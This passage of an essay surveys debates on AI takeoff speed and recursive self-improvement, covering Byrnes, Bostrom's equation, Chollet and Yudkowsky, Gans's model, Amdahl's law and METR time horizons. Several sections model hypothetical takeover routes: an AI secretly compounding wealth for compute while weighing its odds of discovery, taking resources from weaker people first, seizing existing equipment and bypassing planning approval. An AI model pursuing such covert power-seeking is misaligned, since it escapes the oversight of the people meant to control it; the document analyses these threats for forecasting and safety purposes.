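Joar Skalse, also an AI researcher, questions whether the gap in intelligence between humans and other apes is so large. People often argue that because humans can build spaceships and monkeys can't, intelligence must vary enormously between minds, so AI could be as far above us as we are above monkeys. In *How Smart Are Humans?*, he replies that humans couldn't reach space without language either, and that nobody knows what orangutans would eventually achieve if they had it.

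Skalse considers the possibility that humans have an inborn ability to use complex language but are otherwise only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps by a factor of 1.5. Most of the gap between humans and apes would then come from a single change that can't happen twice. AI might still become considerably more intelligent than us, but we would get "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". He calls this free speculation, though it fits the tests in which toddlers beat apes mainly on social tasks.

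But language wasn't the last big gain. Farming produced surpluses, trade and cities, which led to writing and let some people spend their lives on one subject. Hanson, who doubts sudden takeoffs, allows for up to three bursts of improvement in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Skalse's argument is therefore a good reason not to infer another jump from the ape comparison, but it can't rule one out.

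Commenters also point out that AIs could share knowledge much better than people do. Teaching a student to match an exceptional expert takes years and often fails, but copying a trained AI preserves everything it has learned. One commenter thinks a genius running at 10,000 times human speed, on 10,000 times as many processors, would effectively be a god.

In what appears to be his reply, Skalse accepts that unchecked AIs would end up with most of the power on Earth. He still thinks the source of that power matters, because if it comes from many moderately clever copies working together, people could keep the copies apart and still get useful work from them. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that keeping copies apart is harder than it sounds, because OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents involved.

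He also points out that AI can make huge gains by rewriting itself only if its first methods are far from the best possible. For some problems, each extra yes-or-no choice may double the work, so a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more choices. If the human brain is close to the limit, AI will need more computers and data to get much further, and people can restrict those.

But the brain is probably not close to the limit for AI research, which our ancestors never had to do. One commenter mentions a neural network method described in a *Nature* paper in 2000. Researchers ignored it for about a decade, and it became dominant only around 2015. An AI that just read all the old papers and tried their best ideas might find quite a few improvements like this.

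### An undiscovered core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, returns to the idea of a threshold but expects a new kind of AI to cross it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack.

His main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome. Evolution didn't have time to change much after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people have used the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets.

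Language models get nearly all their power from imitating human writing, in Byrnes's view. Children can do something else. If they grow up without a grammatical language, they can create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. (Deaf children created that language together, though, so it also shows what a group can do.)

Byrnes thinks that once someone understands this core, human-level AI could train on a single gaming graphics card. Getting from an AI that seems irrelevant to superintelligence might then take 0–30 person-years of research. By his account, *AI 2027* estimates millions of person-years for the same step. He thinks the step would take at most two calendar years and might happen within one training run, without the AI needing to improve itself. Its developers might still be testing it when it gained a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough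 to achieve complete world domination.

Followers of Christiano would ask why nobody has found something so valuable. Byrnes admits that in highly profitable technologies, people rarely make sudden breakthroughs that they could have made many years earlier. But he says it does sometimes happen, and gives Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as examples.

He also argues that for progress to be smooth, something would have to hold the new AI back for years after it became impressive but before it became superintelligent. He can't think what that would be, since developers could quickly make it larger, run it faster or create more copies.

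This isn't very strong evidence, because engineers often run into unexpected obstacles. The cortex shows that a powerful learning method exists, but not that a cheap computer could run it or that people could improve a weak version so quickly. Simpler brains were useful to animals for hundreds of millions of years before humans appeared. Hanson's thousands of small insights might also be necessary. Byrnes expects neuroscience papers to supply many of them, but he acknowledges that nobody yet knows how the cortex works.

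### Has AI progress been sudden so far?

These views lead to different expectations about how fast AI will improve and how many developers will be near the front.

| | Expected progress | Developers near the front |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A sudden jump, perhaps after little visible change | Probably one |
| Hanson | Many small improvements that add up | Several |
| Christiano | Very fast but fairly smooth | Several, with rivals slightly behind |
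| Skalse | Limited by computing power and data | No clear prediction |
| Byrnes | A sudden jump after someone finds a new kind of AI | Probably one |

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a useful test because it combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put GPT-4 at 125.8 in March 2023, o1 at 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. After April 2024, the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, it rose by about 16 points a year. Progress sped up and then stayed fairly steady, which fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's.

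All four of those models come from OpenAI, but scores this far apart don't show how often the lead changed hands in between. On a similar measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the lead has moved quickly. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 53 points, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, according to Artificial Analysis's page for that model. So at least two developers were near the front, as Hanson would expect, though they are very large companies rather than a broad community.

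An index that averages many abilities can hide a jump in one of them. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation reported best scores of 0.5% for models available in March 2026, 30% in July and 63% in September. Steady improvement can produce jumps like this. Suppose a task has ten steps and the AI must get all of them right. If its success rate on each step rises from 60% to 90%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.6% to 35%. At 95% per step, its success rate on the whole task is 60%.

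*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues on Yudkowsky's behalf that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know what to measure. If taking power requires a long series of steps without a serious mistake, an AI's chance of succeeding could rise suddenly even while an index of AI capability climbs at its usual pace.

A steadily rising index also doesn't guarantee that rivals will stay close. If the leader gains v points a year and others need L years to copy each advance, the lead is about v × L. At 15 points a year and a delay of three months, that is about 4 points. If progress became ten times as fast and the delay stayed the same, the lead would be about 38 points, nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that fast progress could take place inside a laboratory before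 the developer releases anything, so outsiders might not see the lead.

The record is even weaker evidence against Byrnes, because he is predicting what will happen after someone finds a different kind of AI. Until then, he expects language models to keep getting better and more widespread. He thinks they will never be able to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, so it would count against him if one did. Evidence in his favour might arrive too late to be much use, since he expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent.

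## How quickly could an AI turn thinking into more intelligence and more power?

Even if an AI suddenly became far more capable inside a laboratory, as Byrnes expects, it wouldn't immediately control anything new. How fast its ability grows is a separate question from how fast it can turn that ability into money, equipment and influence. An AI might become much cleverer in a month and then have to wait two years for a factory. It might also gain power without becoming any cleverer, if companies kept giving it more to do.

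### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence contains a simple equation for how fast ability grows. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes it as

dI/dt = O/R,

where I is a system's intelligence and dI/dt is the speed at which it rises. O is *optimization power*, the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is *recalcitrance*, its resistance to improvement. Bostrom gives no units for any of these, so the equation is more useful for organising an argument than for making predictions.

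At first, people supply all the effort to improve the AI. Once the AI does some of the work, the total effort rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But researchers often find the easy improvements first, so recalcitrance may rise too. In one of Benthall's examples, recalcitrance and effort both rise linearly with intelligence. The two effects roughly cancel, and intelligence grows by about the same amount each year.

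We can combine the two effects in a single number, p. Suppose that

dI/dt = 0.5 × I^p,

with time in years and a starting intelligence of 1. Each doubling of intelligence then multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^p.

| p | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.4 |
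| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 16.00 | No limit |

When p is 1.5, intelligence reaches 1,600 about five weeks before the end of the fourth year and then grows without limit as the year ends. Nothing real can grow without limit, so the equation must stop applying before then, presumably because the AI runs out of chips, electricity or ideas. The AI could still become extremely intelligent before that happens.

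Much of the dispute about explosive growth is therefore about p. The early figures don't help much to settle it, because after a year the AI with p = 1.5 is only 14% ahead of the one with p = 0.5, and no real measure of intelligence is precise enough to make that difference easy to interpret.

### Would self-improvement run into a limit?

Benthall argues that recalcitrance is high for at least one essential skill, prediction, which an AI would need for tasks such as hacking and persuasion. He imagines a system that starts with some beliefs and updates them with Bayes's rule, the formula for how evidence should change a probability. The system could predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting with better beliefs, or collecting better data.

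Most of these improvements have a limit. The system's calculations can at best be perfect, and its hardware limits its speed. It can't reason its way to better starting beliefs, because these are by definition what it believes before it sees any evidence. Better data has no obvious limit, but the system has to interact with the world to get it.

This is a good reason to think that an AI cut off from new data and hardware would eventually stop improving, but it doesn't show that the AI would stop anywhere near human ability. Fifty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a million billion ways, so a system that reasons about a complicated situation has to use shortcuts, and better shortcuts could help it a great deal. Benthall says that his argument isn't decisive, but he concludes that worry about this kind of AI disaster is misplaced.

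### Chollet's case, and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet went further in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an organisation Yudkowsky co-founded.)

Chollet thinks intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of tools. He compares improving only the brain to speeding up the conveyor belt to get more out of a factory line. He adds that self-improving systems are already common. Better robots help make better robots, and people with money can use it to make more, but neither process grows explosively, because some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck.

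Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but he denies that it must need a lot. One of his examples is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased:

chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

The rule starts at 50% and gets roughly the right answer for almost any coin within about a dozen tosses. A program that already knew the coin's bias would have little advantage after that. Yudkowsky makes an exception for cases where the first few tosses are very important to your survival. The island of tigers is such a case, because the castaway may not live long enough to learn from a dozen mistakes.

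His best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go without studying any human games. Within three days it played far better than people who had inherited centuries of knowledge about the game. So a machine can sometimes quickly surpass what a whole culture has learned. But AlphaGo Zero knew the exact rules and could simulate as many games as it needed. An AI can practise mathematics and much of programming in a similar way, but not winning elections.

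Yudkowsky replies that clever agents look for ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research. People have avoided stagnation partly by putting more researchers to work. An AI could add researchers by running more copies of itself, as long as it could get the chips.

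### Getting the chips

An AI that needs more computers to become more intelligent has to use its current intelligence to get them.

An AI could get around this by starting small. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models an AI that takes resources from weaker people first and then from stronger ones. In the model, the resources it has taken must always be enough for its next increase in power, and the first increase must require none. Cortés did something similar when each victory brought him allies for the next. An AI might begin by borrowing or by selling its work.

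Suppose that an AI secretly invests in computers and its wealth grows by 10% a month. It would take six years to become 1,000 times as rich. If it were clever enough to make 20% a month, it would take a little over three. With a 2% chance of discovery each month, the slower AI would have a 23% chance of staying hidden until then, and the faster one a 46% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show that an AI, like the castaway, reduces its own risk by preparing faster.

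An AI can get more chips openly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a better model can bring its developer more revenue, which pays for more chips. But the developer owns those chips and can decide what runs on them, so they make the AI more capable without necessarily giving it more control.

### Would an AI build something stronger than itself?

Gans built his model mainly to show that an AI might choose not to become more powerful. He imagines an economy in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one, and an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If the AI could simply buy more strength at a low enough price, it would keep buying until it could seize everything.

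Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on a separate, specialised AI. An AI specialised in gaining power would have different goals from the paperclip maker, would want its resources, and would be strong enough to take them. The paperclip maker would foresee this and leave the new AI switched off, since it would have the same trouble controlling the new AI that people have controlling the paperclip maker. It could safely switch on AIs that only did research, because they would have no power to take anything.

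Gans's result is a problem for the idea that any clever AI would immediately build a cleverer one. If people don't know how to pass on their goals to a machine, a machine may not know how to do it either. But the result depends on the successor being a separate agent with different goals. Gans says that the danger returns if one integrated AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals, and that his paper can't determine whether this is possible. An AI might also avoid the problem by making exact copies of itself, because they would start with the same goals.

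The model also leaves out coalitions, which have decided many human conflicts. Several weak agents might switch on a strong one if they thought they could restrain it together. The model's separation between research and power is also doubtful, because an AI that designs better chips or weapons is doing research that also brings power.

People are already in the position of Gans's paperclip maker, and they are still building AIs they can't fully control. Some don't believe the danger is real, and others fear a competitor will build the system first. An AI with rivals might make the same choice.

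### How much do slow steps hold everything back?

An AI that has become very clever still has to get things done. Suppose that 20% of a project consists of experiments that nobody can hurry, such as waiting for cells to grow. If an AI does everything else 100 times as fast, the project takes

0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208

of its original time, so it goes only 4.8 times as fast. A one-year project would take two and a half months, nearly all of it waiting. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

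| Share of the work that can't be hurried | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |

Once an AI thinks fast, it gains little from thinking even faster and much more from needing fewer experiments. At 100 times normal speed, an AI that could cut the slow share of the project from 20% to 5% would finish in less than a third of the time. Intelligence could matter most here, because a good scientist can often learn from one well-chosen experiment what a poor one would learn from ten.

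In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, progress might be only 50 times as fast. By the formula above, that means only about 2% of the work could not be sped up. But he also guesses that computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up today's research by at most five times, which suggests that computing takes up to 80% of the time. If it took the full 80% and researchers could not reduce it, faster thinking could make research at most 1.25 times as fast. Yudkowsky's figure is much higher because he expects the fast thinkers to change their methods and run smaller experiments. Nobody has tested whether they could, and how fast AI could improve depends heavily on it.

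The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces code so quickly that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic. The company calls this a case of Amdahl's law. Unlike the speed at which cells grow, this limit is partly a choice. Anthropic could let AI check more of the code, at the risk of missing something dangerous, and a company in a close race would be tempted to do that.

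Work with physical materials can also require skills that are hard to learn from text. In a laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, beginners with help from AI did no better on the main measure than beginners without it. This supports Lee's view that advice isn't enough when someone has to do the work by hand. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial seems to have tested the much stronger models of 2026. Hong's trial also tested AI as an adviser to beginners. An AI that hired experienced technicians or ran an automated laboratory might do much better.

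Slow steps therefore limit manufacturing much more than hacking or persuasion, so an AI in a hurry would probably try to take over existing equipment instead of making its own.

### How fast is AI's ability growing?

One of the most widely used measures of AI progress is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated horizons of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. At the slower rate, it would grow 3.6-fold in a year, and at the faster rate, 17-fold.

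The true recent rate is probably somewhat lower than the one in the January table. METR corrected its method in March, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) used a stricter version of the measure, in which the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, and gave a doubling time of about four months, which is still about an eightfold increase each year.

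METR can no longer measure the best models well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, close to the most METR could measure without new tasks. METR considers longer estimates unreliable. If the horizon was 16 hours when METR tested the model in March 2026, it would reach a working month 10 months later at the fastest of these rates, or 22 months later at the slowest. We can't yet tell which rate is closer to the truth, because the test doesn't have enough hard tasks.

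A long horizon is also less impressive than it sounds. An AI that succeeds half the time at 16-hour tasks would complete five in a row only about 3% of the time, if its failures were independent and it couldn't correct them. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so success on them doesn't show that an AI could run a company for a month.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A rapid rise in ability doesn't show that AI is causing the rise, because developers are also hiring more people and buying more chips. In Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the important quantity is a reproduction number like the one for an infectious disease:

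reproduction number = (share passed on × boost to research) / rate at which research gets harder.

The boost is how much a better AI could help research, and the share passed on is how much of that help survives testing and other delays to reach the next AI. If this number is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows with each round of development, like the neutrons in Fermi's reactor, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. AI could progress very quickly even with a number below 1, just because people were spending heavily on it. The number could also pass 1 some time before anyone noticed.

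The length of each round limits how quickly an AI can improve. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and rounds of six months, an improvement's effect could grow by a factor of at most 2.25 in a year, however much research the developer did between rounds. With rounds of one month, it could grow by a factor of about 130. An AI that wanted to improve quickly would therefore have a strong reason to shorten the time between versions, and a developer could lengthen it to stay in control.

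Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can reach the threshold together when none could alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and another 0.4 from copying the other's improvements. The total is 1.1, so both keep accelerating. This supports Hanson's picture of progress in a community of developers, but it also means that a slowdown at one laboratory might not stop the process.

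Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI has reached such a threshold. In their simplest model of AI that helps with research, growth depends on how much faster developers find new improvements when their methods are 1% more efficient. If they find them less than 1% faster, growth gradually slows unless people add more resources. If they find them exactly 1% faster, growth is exponential, and if more than 1% faster, growth accelerates by itself. The dispute over p is about the same question, but researchers could measure this version of it.

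They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. It scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was little clear evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. If that entire gain came from those 16 points, each point was worth

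4^(1/16) − 1 = 9%.

This is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, each point would be worth only about 4%.

Even a feedback loop that would fade without people could more than double the effect of their work. At 9% a point, the loop has a strength of about 0.56 in the model, where 1 is the threshold for sustaining itself. Each 1% that people add to research effort would eventually lead to another 0.56% through better AI, then about 0.32%, and so on, for a total of 2.3%.

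The threshold is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, while research effort triples. But they also cite an estimate that it falls to a tenth each year. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold from 15% a point to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation helps show what matters, but it can't yet settle whether the acceleration would sustain itself.

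### Why AI can lead more research without doubling its speed

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. But the company has reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

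Amdahl's law helps explain how both can be true. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do at least half the work. This calculation leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead and its ability to try ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Still, the share of research that an AI leads could rise a long way before progress became much faster, and then the speed could rise sharply as the last human steps disappeared. Research could go up to 10 times as fast at a 90% share, and up to 100 times as fast at 99%.

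According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress might stall, it might keep making companies more efficient while people choose the direction, or it might become fully recursive, with AI improving itself. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it doesn't see the curves flattening. This is fairly weak evidence, since many curves that eventually flatten look exponential for a long time. On a standard S-curve, something that has reached 10% of its ceiling is still growing at 90% of its original exponential rate.

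### Faster research may not mean more power

Even if AI research began to accelerate by itself, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of the work than with others. If a program already uses half of a chip's potential, for instance, an AI can at most double its efficiency, and then has to find improvements elsewhere. Progress could therefore come in a burst that ends when the easy parts are finished. Developers might also find that their new methods work well only with much more computing power, so the AI would have to wait for more chips.

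What the AI gets better at also matters. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help an AI improve AI from the broad ones that affect the rest of the economy. An AI can practise making programs run faster almost without limit, because a computer can quickly check the result. It's harder to check whether a military plan would work or whether an ally would stay loyal. An AI might therefore become superhuman at designing its successors while still only moderately good at getting what it wants from people.

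An AI that was brilliant at research might discover how to learn from very few examples, and could then learn politics or war much faster than people do. If its developers noticed only its progress in research, they might give it more responsibility before they realised how broad its abilities had become.

People can also slow the process at many points. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition can affect how fast AI improves even if the opponents know nothing about algorithms, though it doesn't stop anyone from using existing chips. An AI whose growth depended on new buildings would have to persuade planning committees to approve them or find a way to proceed without approval.
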